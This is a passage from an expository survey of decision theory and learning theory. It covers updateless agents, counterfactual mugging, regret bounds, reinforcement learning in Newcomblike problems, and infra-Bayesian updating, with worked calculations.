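|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Updateless | pay | pay | pay for ever |
| Open-minded, as in Macé and colleagues | pay | pay | pay for ever |
| Learning-UDT | either | eventually pay | impossible to satisfy |
| Eventual Learning, f(t) = t/2 | pay | pay | pay for a time, then refuse |

The table assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes. The last row also depends on the delay, since setting f(t) = t also satisfies Eventual Learning but makes the agent fully updateful. Demski wants the agent to learn more slowly, so that when it faces new coins it learns to pay.

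An agent that follows Eventual Learning is dynamically inconsistent. By its original prior, every refusal from week 200 on gives up $4,950, so the agent would have reason to bind itself in advance. Demski considers this objection and replies that a recommendation from a crude early prior isn't necessarily a good reason to act. A designer who couldn't tell which of two priors matched human beliefs would want an AI to find out, rather than keep acting on an even mixture of the two. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would choose to remain UDT agents, a property called *tiling*, but he and two co-authors have since sketched basic tiling results.

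Alternatively, the agent could remain fully updateless but use a prior that limits how much one branch can depend on another. Demski compares this to the common assumption in learning theory that the world contains no traps, meaning mistakes an agent can never undo. But he concedes that reality may contain lizards or a persistent Omega, in which case the agent would be wrong about them.

Demski also considers letting the branches bargain over the policy, as Scott Garrabrant and Alexander Appel suggested to him. Suppose Omega will ask five times about the same toss, and the agent starts with $500. Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal, and Demski assumes that each branch would have nothing without a deal.

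| Payments | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The branches agree on two payments, although five would give the highest expected wealth. The result depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If each branch would keep its $500, the tails branch could only lose by bargaining, and the agent would never pay. Demski says the whole idea still needs working out.

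In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agrees that an agent can't both learn and keep to its prior perfectly. She would have the agent keep its prior about the physical world but learn about mathematics. Such an agent would presumably pay when Omega uses a coin and refuse when Omega uses a digit the agent has already worked out. It would also have no reason to avoid thinking.

Soto has doubts about this kind of division because the boundary between observing and calculating isn't sharp (an agent that reads a digit off a calculator's screen is arguably doing both), and because other agents may gain an advantage by ignoring calculations as well. Kosoy states her position as a condition on regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and what the best policy for the true hypothesis would have achieved. She believes the condition implies something like Eventual Learning but hasn't yet proved it.

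## What learning theory asks of a decision-maker

Unlike a condition on regret, CDT, EDT and UDT take a model of the world as given and prescribe how to choose with it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) follow this approach in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. They give the agent a probability distribution over its actions, its observations and a hidden state, assume this model is accurate where it matters, and ask how CDT and EDT apply to a series of decisions. They find one natural extension of CDT but two of EDT, since the agent can condition on its next action alone or on its whole policy.

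In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Kosoy argues that settling how an agent should choose with a model requires asking how it could learn one. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that a predictor has foreseen its choice. But a realistic agent has to learn everything it knows, normally through a series of experiences. So Kosoy imagines an agent that plays the game repeatedly and uses *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and coming to favour those that have brought more reward. She says any such agent ends up taking one box because doing so brings more money. In the model it learns, taking one box causes the million to appear, even though the choice doesn't physically cause this.

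Kosoy would therefore specify an agent by a performance guarantee. Whichever hypothesis in some broad class is true, the agent should eventually do about as well as if it had known the truth from the start.

Demski agreed that decision theory and learning belong together. But the agent he has in mind may never have met a predictor, so it has to learn what to do by reasoning about smaller problems of the same kind. Another commenter, Chris Leong, defended the usual approach by comparing it to calculus. People use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing space is infinitely divisible, and they can likewise use a model that separates learning from choosing without believing the two are separate. That works if the model is a good approximation, but the thought experiments can't show that it is, because they stipulate what the agent knows.

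### Regret

Let μ be a hypothesis about the environment, π a policy and r₁, r₂, … the rewards in successive rounds. The regret of π under μ after T rounds is

Reg(π, μ, T) = max over π′ of E[r₁ + … + r_T | μ, π′] − E[r₁ + … + r_T | μ, π].

The first term is what an agent that knew μ from the start could expect. A learner usually falls short of this because it has to find out about μ. But the average shortfall per round, Reg(π, μ, T)/T, should tend to zero as T grows. Regret with this property is called *sublinear*.

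Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. A learner whose regret is √T is 100 behind the best policy after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 behind after a million. A learner that earns 0.01 less than the best policy in every round is also 100 behind after 10,000 rounds, but 10,000 behind after a million. Its regret is linear because its shortfall per round never shrinks.

Kosoy usually works with an agent that discounts later rewards, and she studies what happens as the discount becomes slight. She prefers this to fixing the discount and studying what happens as time goes to infinity, because an agent's performance a million years from now matters little if it cares mainly about the next thousand.

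### What the guarantee has to cover

Kosoy's programme has three requirements that matter for problems with predictors:

- The guarantee should hold under each hypothesis, and not only on average over the prior.
- It should be useful even if none of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly.
- It should allow *policy-dependent environments*, where what happens can depend on the agent's whole policy.

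Kosoy defends the first requirement in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). She suggests that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, so a theory of learning has to cover each possible fact separately. An agent can also do well on average over many possible universes and still do badly in the one it lives in. As further evidence, she notes that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets.

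A bound on average regret also bounds regret under each hypothesis with positive prior probability. If a policy's average regret over the prior is B, its regret under a hypothesis with prior probability p is at most B/p, because regret is never negative. A policy with sublinear average regret therefore has sublinear regret under every such hypothesis. But if p is one in a million, that regret could be a million times the average.

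Even a policy with the best possible average reward can have linear regret if the environment contains traps, where a mistake can't be undone. Suppose that under one hypothesis, choosing A in the first round gives a reward of 1 in every round and choosing B gives 0 in every round, and that the other hypothesis swaps these rewards. An agent that chooses A with probability q has expected regret (1 − q)T under the first hypothesis and qT under the second. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no policy has sublinear regret under both hypotheses.

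If Omega reuses one coin toss every week in the counterfactual mugging, "it landed heads" and "it landed tails" can be two hypotheses. Each week, the agent's policy is either to pay on tails or to refuse. Paying costs $100 under the tails hypothesis, and refusing forgoes $10,000 under the heads hypothesis, so the agent's regret must grow linearly under at least one of the two. The conflict disappears if Omega tosses a new coin each week, because heads and tails then both occur under a single hypothesis, for which the best policy is to pay. A regret guarantee for each hypothesis therefore supports updateless behaviour towards chance events within a hypothesis, but not towards uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

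Other agents can create traps because they remember what has happened. As an alternative to assuming that there are no traps, Kosoy describes starting the agent with some actions known to be safe and letting it use them to discover others. The agent's performance is then guaranteed only relative to policies that stay within what it could safely discover.

Learning can be very slow even without traps. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for entering the correct password of 30 binary digits, and a wrong entry just sends it back to the start. An agent that tries the passwords one by one needs about half a billion attempts on average, although it has only 30 bits to learn. The bound on regret must therefore depend on more than how much the agent has to learn and how quickly it can get from one state to another.

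### Why a predictor breaks realizability

A learning problem is *realizable* if the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. If a Bayesian agent gives the true hypothesis any weight, its predictions eventually match what happens under the policy it follows. The agent may still be wrong about what would have happened under a different policy.

Without realizability, the agent's predictions may never settle down. Gelb gives an example in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. An agent assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and considers every bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the coin lands heads once, then tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times, and so on. After the eight tails, the agent has seen ten tails and five heads, so it gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 65%, just before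 16 heads in a row. The agent keeps making this mistake and takes longer to correct it each time.

Realizability fails when an agent faces a predictor. Suppose Omega predicts Bob by running an exact simulation of him. If one of Bob's hypotheses described Omega exactly, it would have to include the simulation, so Bob would contain a complete model of himself along with everything else he computes. Gelb calls this obstacle *irreflexivity*, meaning that an agent can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent can do. Two agents that try to simulate each other enter an infinite loop, since Alice would have to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on.

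Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein tried to avoid the loop with *reflective oracles*, idealized devices that the agents consult. Kosoy objects that many such oracles exist and the method works only if every agent uses the same one, which in effect requires someone to coordinate the agents' designs in advance.

One reader of Gelb's post pointed out that an agent doesn't always need to compute a hypothesis to recognize that it is true. Suppose the agent knows that a function gives either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, or the size of the largest group with no connections at all. Nobody knows a fast way to calculate either number for large networks. But if the agent asks about ten points that are all connected to one another, an answer of 10 identifies the first function and an answer of 1 the second. Someone replied accepting this but called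 such cases contrived, and thought it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

Kosoy's own solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. (Later versions represent such a hypothesis as a credal set, a set of probability distributions.) In her example, repeated XOR blackmail, one partial hypothesis is that the house has termites 1% of the time whatever the agent does. It doesn't specify when letters arrive, so the agent needn't model the predictor. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that always refuses loses $10,000 per round on average, and a learner with a suitable guarantee must eventually do at least as well. Always paying loses $10,990, so the learner can't keep paying.

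Another partial hypothesis, "if I pay, there are no termites", also fits everything the agent sees. But it allows for the house to have termites when no letter arrives, so it guarantees only that the agent loses no more than $1,000,000 per round. It gives the agent no reason to accept a worse result than the first hypothesis guarantees.

### What an ordinary learner does after tails

Suppose Omega tosses a new coin every round and always predicts correctly what the agent would do on tails in that round. A common kind of learner estimates each action's value in each situation from what followed when it took that action there, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After tails, it comes to estimate the value of paying at −$100 and of refusing at $0 (leaving aside later rounds, which the choice doesn't affect), so it learns to refuse.

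The learner receives the $10,000 prizes, but on heads it has no choice to make, so it never attributes them to paying. If it still pays on 10% of tails to explore, it earns 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $100 = $495 per round on average. As it becomes more confident that refusing is better and explores less, its income falls towards zero and its regret rises to nearly $4,950 per round and stays there.

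A learner that compares whole policies does much better. It could pay on every tails for 100 rounds, then refuse for 100 rounds, and compare the averages. The expected average is $4,950 for paying and $0 for refusing. The observed average for paying would typically differ from $4,950 by about $500, so paying almost always comes out ahead in a single comparison. But a complicated environment allows far too many policies for this learner to try them all.

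The first learner can also learn to pay if Omega uses a simpler rule and predicts that the agent will do whatever it did the last time the coin landed tails. Paying now costs $100 and wins a prize each time the coin lands heads before the next tails, which happens once on average. A learner that takes later rounds into account can learn that paying is worth about $9,900 more than refusing.

### Value-based learners and ratifiable policies

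*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure in general. Its practical example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so careful driving looks better. But once the car always drives carefully and people know this, they start cutting in front of it.

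In their model, a *Newcomblike decision process*, the next state and the reward can depend on the agent's current state, its action and the probabilities in its policy. The version of Newcomb's problem they use has small payoffs. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills box B with probability q. Taking one box is then worth 10q on average, and taking both is worth 10q + 5. Whatever q is, taking both is worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole is worth

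q × 10q + (1 − q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best available given that the agent has this policy. The only strongly ratifiable policy here is always taking both boxes, which yields 5 when the agent could have had 10.

Their main theorem is about *value-based* learners, which estimate the value of actions instead of whole policies. Suppose such a learner tends towards always taking the action with the highest estimate, and its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Then any policy it converges to must be strongly ratifiable in every state it keeps visiting. Otherwise, another action would have a higher estimate in one of those states, and the learner would move away from the policy. In the mugging, refusing after tails is always worth $100 more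 than paying, so if such a learner converges, it must converge to refusing.

A learner that explores too little may never correct its estimates for actions it has stopped taking. Bell and colleagues prove only that if such a learner's policy converges, the resulting policy must be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that all the actions it actually takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, so their theorems don't rule out a learner that always takes one box because it never found out what taking both would bring.

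The theorem restricts Kosoy's claim that any reinforcement learner takes one box. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor foresees the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize unpredictably, Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary learning problem and Kosoy's claim is correct. They think a predictor that knows only the probabilities of the agent's actions is more realistic for AI, because a program can choose pseudo-randomly even when others can read its source code. Later in the thread, Kosoy recognizes that this version is harder, for reasons similar to those that make counterfactual mugging hard.

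If all the probabilities and rewards vary continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists, though the learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death is in the same one. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent's best policy, which is also the only strongly ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An *ε-greedy* learner can never settle on this policy, because it takes the action it thinks is best except when it explores, which it does with a small probability ε.

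A *softmax* learner gives every action some probability, with more for actions of higher estimated value, and becomes less random over time. Bell and colleagues simulated it on a version of the problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, while escaping him earns 10 as before. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the learner reliably found this policy if its randomness fell slowly enough.

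But softmax can fail too. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which the only strongly ratifiable policy is to mix the actions equally, and proved that a softmax learner almost surely never converges. Near the equal mixture, each update tends to push the learner's policy further away. They suspect the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10 and the opponent copies the learner's probabilities. In five simulated runs, an ε-greedy learner kept switching between the three actions in longer and longer cycles, but the researchers haven't proved that it never settles.

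These results do not cover learners that estimate the value of whole policies. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that such learners usually converge to the best policy among those they consider. Bell and colleagues still think value-based learning is worth improving, because it is well developed and most real problems are only partly Newcomblike.

### Two kinds of regret

How one measures regret can also affect whether a learner looks successful. Suppose the predictor in a repeated Newcomb's problem expects the agent to repeat its last choice. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000 per round. If we measure regret by holding its past choices fixed, its regret grows by $1,000 per round, because it could have had $1,000 more in any round by taking both boxes. An agent that always takes both boxes has no regret by this measure, although it earns only $1,000 per round.

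Much of the theory of learning against an opponent measures regret in this way. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the measure loses much of its meaning when the opponent reacts to what the player does. Write X₁, X₂, … for the player's actions and f_t for the loss in round t, which can depend on all the actions so far. When the comparison is with always playing a single action y, the two measures are:

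Ordinary regret = max over y of E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

Policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret compares the player with someone who plays y while the opponent still reacts to the player's real actions, whereas policy regret lets the opponent react to y from the start. In the repeated Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes has a policy regret of about $999,000 per round, and always taking one box has none.

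Arora and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent. Some action y has a positive probability p of being the player's first move. An opponent can then set a trap by imposing a loss of 1 in every later round if the player started with y, and no loss otherwise. The player's policy regret grows by about p per round, while its ordinary regret is zero because no later action changes the loss.

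Sublinear policy regret is possible if the opponent's reactions depend only on the player's last m actions. The player can achieve it by dividing the game into blocks, playing the same action throughout each block and learning only from the block's average loss. Only the first m rounds of a block can be affected by the player's actions in earlier blocks. Longer blocks reduce this effect but leave fewer blocks to learn from. With the best block length, an ordinary regret bound that grows like √T, where T is the number of rounds, becomes a policy regret bound that grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the bound rises from the order of 1,000 to the order of 10,000.

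A learner sometimes can't keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which, if the player's last two actions were the same, repeating that action pays 1/2 and switching pays 1. If the last two actions differed, the player gets nothing. Always playing the same action earns 1/2 per round, which is the best possible in the long run. But its ordinary regret grows linearly, because a single switch would pay more in any given round, and any player with sublinear ordinary regret earns almost nothing per round. The paper also shows that the conflict disappears when two players both use learning rules that have low ordinary regret and don't react too sharply to the other's recent moves.

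Policy regret is close to the ex ante standard because it compares how the player did with how the player would have done by following a different plan from the beginning. But in this definition the opponent reacts only to what the player has actually done, whereas Omega reacts to what the agent would do on tails, even when the coin lands heads. To cover this case, a hypothesis has to assign a distribution over histories to each whole policy. The hypotheses in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* have this general form, except that they assign each policy a set of weighted possibilities instead of one distribution.

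### Problems that happen only once

Nesov's agent meets Omega only once. Kosoy argues that a learner's behavior over thousands of rounds is still relevant, because it matters how the agent knows that Omega predicts well. An agent that has met many predictors in sequence has had a chance to learn that one-boxing earns more, even if this predictor is new. Without such experience, it is unclear why the agent should trust the prediction.

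Demski considers an agent that knows it is facing its last Newcombian problem. Its choice can't improve any later prediction, so it takes both boxes, and even a fairly weak predictor can predict this. If the agent can foresee which problem will be the last, the same reasoning can extend to the problem before it, and so on back through many earlier rounds.

How much an agent values the future also matters. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, one-boxing costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so it is worthwhile unless the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a thousandth of a dollar now. Kosoy thinks an agent that discounts this steeply should take both boxes, because by its own standards the present round matters most. Demski grants this if the predictor learns only from past rounds, since its first guess is then fixed. But if the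 predictor can predict even the first round correctly by reading the agent's source code, an agent disposed to take one box does better immediately, however little it cares about the future.

Kosoy's reply uses a predictor that simulates the agent at the start of each round. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation for the predictor to simulate, in which case the predictor may predict two-boxing. The agent can learn the partial hypothesis that the box will be full if it avoids such programs and takes one box. It then learns to take one box and to remain predictable.

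The agent still needs many rounds to learn this. Demski would let it practise on small, randomly chosen problems while it thinks, before it faces the real one. It could then discover that deciding early sometimes helps because a weak predictor can see an early decision. Both proposals rely on a series of trials, but Demski's agent can generate its own. In 2019 he hoped for a solution based on learning theory but didn't yet know what it would be.

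### Learning about the other side of the coin

Even an experienced agent may be unable to check what Omega says. After tails, Omega claims that it would have paid $10,000 on heads if the agent were the kind that pays. Kosoy points out that a learner's models normally can't represent such a claim, because they relate observations to earlier actions and observations. She finds it unclear how any agent could learn from experience that Omega responds to what the agent would have done in another branch.

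Her remedy is to let the agent commit before each toss. Committing is then an ordinary action whose results the agent can observe. An agent that commits gains $10,000 in half the rounds and loses $100 in the other half, while one that doesn't commit gets nothing. An ordinary learner can discover that committing earns $4,950 per round on average, without considering what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

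Demski worried that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew much about the world and be stuck with them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments must expire after some finite time, which the agent might be able to choose. Demski agreed that this generally works, except when agents race to commit first. But he would rather start with a good definition of regret and judge commitment methods by whether they help achieve it. Otherwise, the designer has to pick the time limit somewhat arbitrarily.

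Precommitment makes Omega's claim testable, but it doesn't settle Nesov's problem. His agent never had a chance to commit, and both sides already agreed that an agent that can commit should do so. Kosoy accepts this limit, and she isn't convinced that counterfactual mugging is one of the "fair" problems that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve. But she adds that an agent that expects to face such problems might want to create a successor that can precommit.

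In the repeated game, an agent could learn something about Omega's claim even without precommitting. If it pays for 100 rounds and then refuses for 100, it will notice that the prizes stop, either because Omega foresees its policy or because Omega goes by its past payments. The agent can tell which from any heads that come after it has switched to refusing but before the next tails. Those heads still win prizes if Omega goes by past payments, since the agent hasn't refused yet, but not if Omega foresees the policy. Each switch produces one such heads on average. To use this evidence, the agent has to keep track of its policy as well as its actions, which ordinary value-based learners don't do.

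## Beliefs as sets of distributions, and an update rule that keeps the plan

A partial hypothesis such as "the house has termites 1% of the time whatever the agent does" leaves most of the world undescribed. A single probability distribution can't leave anything undescribed, because it assigns a probability to everything. Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), proposed using a set of distributions as one hypothesis. They call the resulting theory *infra-Bayesianism*.

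### Credal sets and the worst case

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. If only two outcomes are possible, a distribution is determined by the probability of the first outcome, so a credal set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, here the two endpoints. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

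Under a credal set C, a policy has a range of expected utilities, one for each distribution. The agent ranks policies by the bottom of that range,

V(π) = min over μ in C of E[U | μ, π],

and chooses the policy with the highest V. Kosoy and Appel give the name Murphy to the imaginary opponent who picks the worst distribution. Convexity makes no difference to the choice, since an average of two distributions never gives a lower expected utility than the worse of the two. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility maximization.

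In an interview with Filan on the AI research podcast AXRP, Kosoy describes a credal set as a property that the world might have. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The credal set contains every distribution that makes this certain, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits, which could come from a process that no computer could predict. Averaging these distributions into one wouldn't work, because the average would make definite predictions about the odd-numbered bits. Kosoy says Bayesian agents dogmatically believe that the world is simple enough for them to compute, because all their hypotheses are.

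An agent can hold many such hypotheses and give each a prior probability. It then values a policy by taking the worst case within each hypothesis and averaging those worst cases over the prior. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to separate uncertainty that an agent can reasonably average over from *Knightian* uncertainty, where it has no grounds for assigning probabilities.

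If the true distribution is in the set, a policy gets at least its worst-case value on average. It gets more if the parts of the world that the set leaves undescribed turn out better than the worst case. For suitable classes of hypotheses, a patient learner eventually gets nearly the highest value that the true hypothesis guarantees. That may be much less than an agent with a complete description of the world could get. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) applies this to an agent that groups many states of its environment together. The agent can make no assumptions about what happens inside each group and still have a guarantee for the detailed environment.

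### An urn that makes the agent switch

The worst-case rule works well for choosing a policy in advance, but problems arise when the agent learns something, as a version of Daniel Ellsberg's urn shows. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent bets on red or black, and the bet pays 1 if the ball drawn is either the chosen color or yellow.

Let β be the share of black balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. A bet on black wins with probability β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3, whatever β is. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent bets on black.

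Someone now draws a ball, tells the agent that the ball isn't yellow, and lets the agent change its bet. The obvious way to revise a credal set is to condition each distribution separately. The probability of red becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + β), which is lowest at β = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. The probability of black becomes β/(1/3 + β), which is 0 if there are no black balls. Betting on red is now worth 1/3 and betting on black is worth nothing, so the agent switches.

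An agent that always switches wins on red and yellow balls, the same result as if it had bet on red from the start. Switching cuts its guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3. This violates dynamic consistency even under Hanany and Klibanoff's restricted definition, because both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow.

The agent's worst case is an urn with no black balls. Two thirds of the balls in that urn are yellow, so the agent would probably have won already. Betting on black looked safe in advance because of those wins, but conditioning each distribution separately leaves them out. It also discards the fact that "not yellow" had a probability of one third in that urn but was certain in an urn without yellow balls.

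### Keeping the value of the other branch

Infra-Bayesianism keeps both pieces of information by replacing each distribution with an *a-measure*, a pair (m, b), where m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor λ ≥ 0, and b ≥ 0 is a constant. If f gives the reward in each possible history, the value of f under the a-measure is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of the rewards weighted by m. Kosoy explained to Filan that the scale factor records how likely the agent was to reach its current branch, while the constant records the expected utility in the other branches. At the start, each distribution μ in a credal set is the a-measure (μ, 0).

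When the agent observes something, each a-measure changes as follows:

(m, b) → (mL, b + m((1 − L)g))

- L marks the observed event. It is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest.
- mL is what remains of m after the agent deletes the histories that don't fit. The agent doesn't scale the remainder up to 1.
- g is the reward function, which gives the reward of each history under the agent's plan. Multiplying it by 1 − L leaves only the rewards in histories that the observation has ruled out.
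- m((1 − L)g) is the expected reward from those histories. The agent adds it to the constant.

In the urn, "not yellow" leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and β on black. Yellow had weight 2/3 − β and paid 1, so the constant is 2/3 − β. The two bets are then worth:

| Bet | Value for a given β | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Black | β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red | 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β | 1/3 |

These are the values from before the draw, and the agent keeps its bet on black.

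The same thing happens in general. If the agent considers a continuation with rewards f, the updated a-measure values it at

m(Lf) + b + m((1 − L)g) = m(Lf + (1 − L)g) + b.

The right-hand side is the value the original a-measure assigned to the whole plan of getting f if the event occurs and g if it doesn't. So the worst case over the updated set equals the worst case for the whole plan, and the agent ranks its options as it would have in advance. Because the constant includes the value of the branches that didn't happen, the agent can update on what it sees and still follow its original plan.

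The agent does have to know what its plan would have earned in those branches. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the face it saw and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin lands heads, it gets 0 for saying "heads" and 1 for saying "tails". If it lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever it says.

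Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent conditions each environment separately, either answer might earn 1 or 0, so it sees no difference between them. With the constant included, the values are:

| Would have said on tails | Says on heads | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |
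| "heads" | "heads" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "heads" | "tails" | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0 |

The first number in each sum is the constant. The best plan is to say "tails" whichever way the coin lands. But an agent that would have mistakenly said "heads" if the coin had landed tails should also say "heads" when it lands heads, because the first environment is now the worst case.

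### Renormalization and Bayes' rule

Bayesians scale probabilities back up to 1 after an observation. The infra-Bayesian version involves a shift as well as a scale. Assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let E(0) be the worst-case value of the updated set if the agent gets 0 everywhere in the observed branch, and E(1) the worst-case value if it gets 1 everywhere there. The agent replaces each a-measure (m, b) with

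(m, b − E(0)) / (E(1) − E(0)).

Every a-measure gets the same shift and scale, so the ranking of options doesn't change. In the urn example, E(0) is the lowest value of 2/3 − β, which is 0, and E(1) is 1/3 + β + (2/3 − β) = 1, so the updated set needs no adjustment.

With only one distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent knows that each colour makes up a third of the urn. After "not yellow", it has weights of 1/3 on red and 1/3 on black, and a constant of 1/3. Then E(0) = 1/3 and E(1) = 1. Subtracting 1/3 from the constant leaves 0, and dividing by 2/3 turns the weights into 1/2 and 1/2, as conditioning would.

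The constant cancels in this case because it adds the same amount to every option. It can affect a decision only if it differs between members of the set, since it then helps determine which member is worst. So an infra-Bayesian agent that treats counterfactual mugging as a single distribution, with the payoff on heads already fixed, refuses to pay, as any Bayesian would. To pay, it needs a hypothesis that leaves the predictor's forecast open.

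When the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, it applies Bayes' rule with each hypothesis's gap E(1) − E(0) in place of the probability of the observation. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the urn with unknown β and to an urn with a third of each colour. The gaps are 1 and 2/3, so after "not yellow" the weights become 0.6 and 0.4. Betting on black is then worth 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6, and betting on red is worth 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.4.

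The gap measures how much the agent's actions in the observed branch can improve the worst case, rather than the branch's probability. With β unknown, the probability of "not yellow" could be anything from 1/3 to 1, but the gap is exactly 1. If nothing the agent does in the branch can improve the worst case under some hypothesis, the gap is zero and that hypothesis drops out of the prior. Renormalization fails if the gap is zero for every hypothesis, much as Bayes' rule fails on an event of probability zero.

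### Infradistributions

An *infradistribution* is, roughly, a closed and convex set of a-measures that satisfies E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, plus some technical conditions. Different sets can give the same worst-case value for every possible reward function, in which case they never lead to different choices. Kosoy and Appel therefore add every point that would leave all these values unchanged, so that equivalent sets become identical. (Some of the added points contain negative weights, but the agent never needs these to calculate a worst case.)

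Updating a credal set usually doesn't produce another credal set, because the constants differ. An infradistribution remains an infradistribution after an update, so the agent can update again with each new observation. Aryal and colleagues point out that a program often needs to store only the corners of the set, just as a polygon can be stored as a list of vertices. The update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners.

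Kosoy prefers to think of an infradistribution as a function that takes a reward function and returns its worst-case expected value. For an ordinary distribution this function is linear, so the value of an average of two bets is the average of their values. For an infradistribution it is *concave*, so the average of two bets can be worth more than the average of their values. In the urn, a ticket that pays 1 only on black has a worst-case expected value of 0, as does a ticket that pays 1 only on yellow. Half of each ticket pays 1/2 on either colour and has a worst-case expected value of 1/3.

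### What the theory takes from economics

Kosoy told Filan that she built infra-Bayesianism on the existing theory of imprecise probability, although she had read little of it when she had the idea. She regards the connection to reinforcement learning as the main novelty.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case rule a well-known foundation in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They showed that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, including a liking for hedges, chooses as if by the worst expected utility over a credal set. Their *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) also contains the central idea of the update. To compare two options after an event, they assume that both would have had the same payoffs if the event had not happened, and then apply the original preferences to the completed options. Those payoffs play the role of g. One of their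 rules sets them to the best possible outcome, which gives the same answer in the urn because yellow pays the full prize. Kosoy and Appel instead take g from the agent's own plan and use a-measures to store the result.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep ordinary credal sets and restore consistency by letting the plan affect which distributions the agent conditions. In the urn, for example, dropping every β below 1/3 would be enough. After "not yellow", betting on black would then be worth at least 1/2, while betting on red would still be worth only 1/3.

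### Is the worst case too cautious?

Suppose a $1 ticket pays $1 million if the next ball from the urn is black. There may be no black balls, so the worst-case value of buying it is −$1, and the agent refuses. Most people would consider this absurd. An agent whose only hypothesis is "anything could happen" is even worse off, since it may have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

The main reply is that the agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, not across all of them. Suppose it gives weight q to the narrower hypothesis that at least 1% of the balls are black. Buying the ticket gains at least $9,999 on average under that hypothesis and loses at most $1 under the other, so the agent buys if q is above one in ten thousand.

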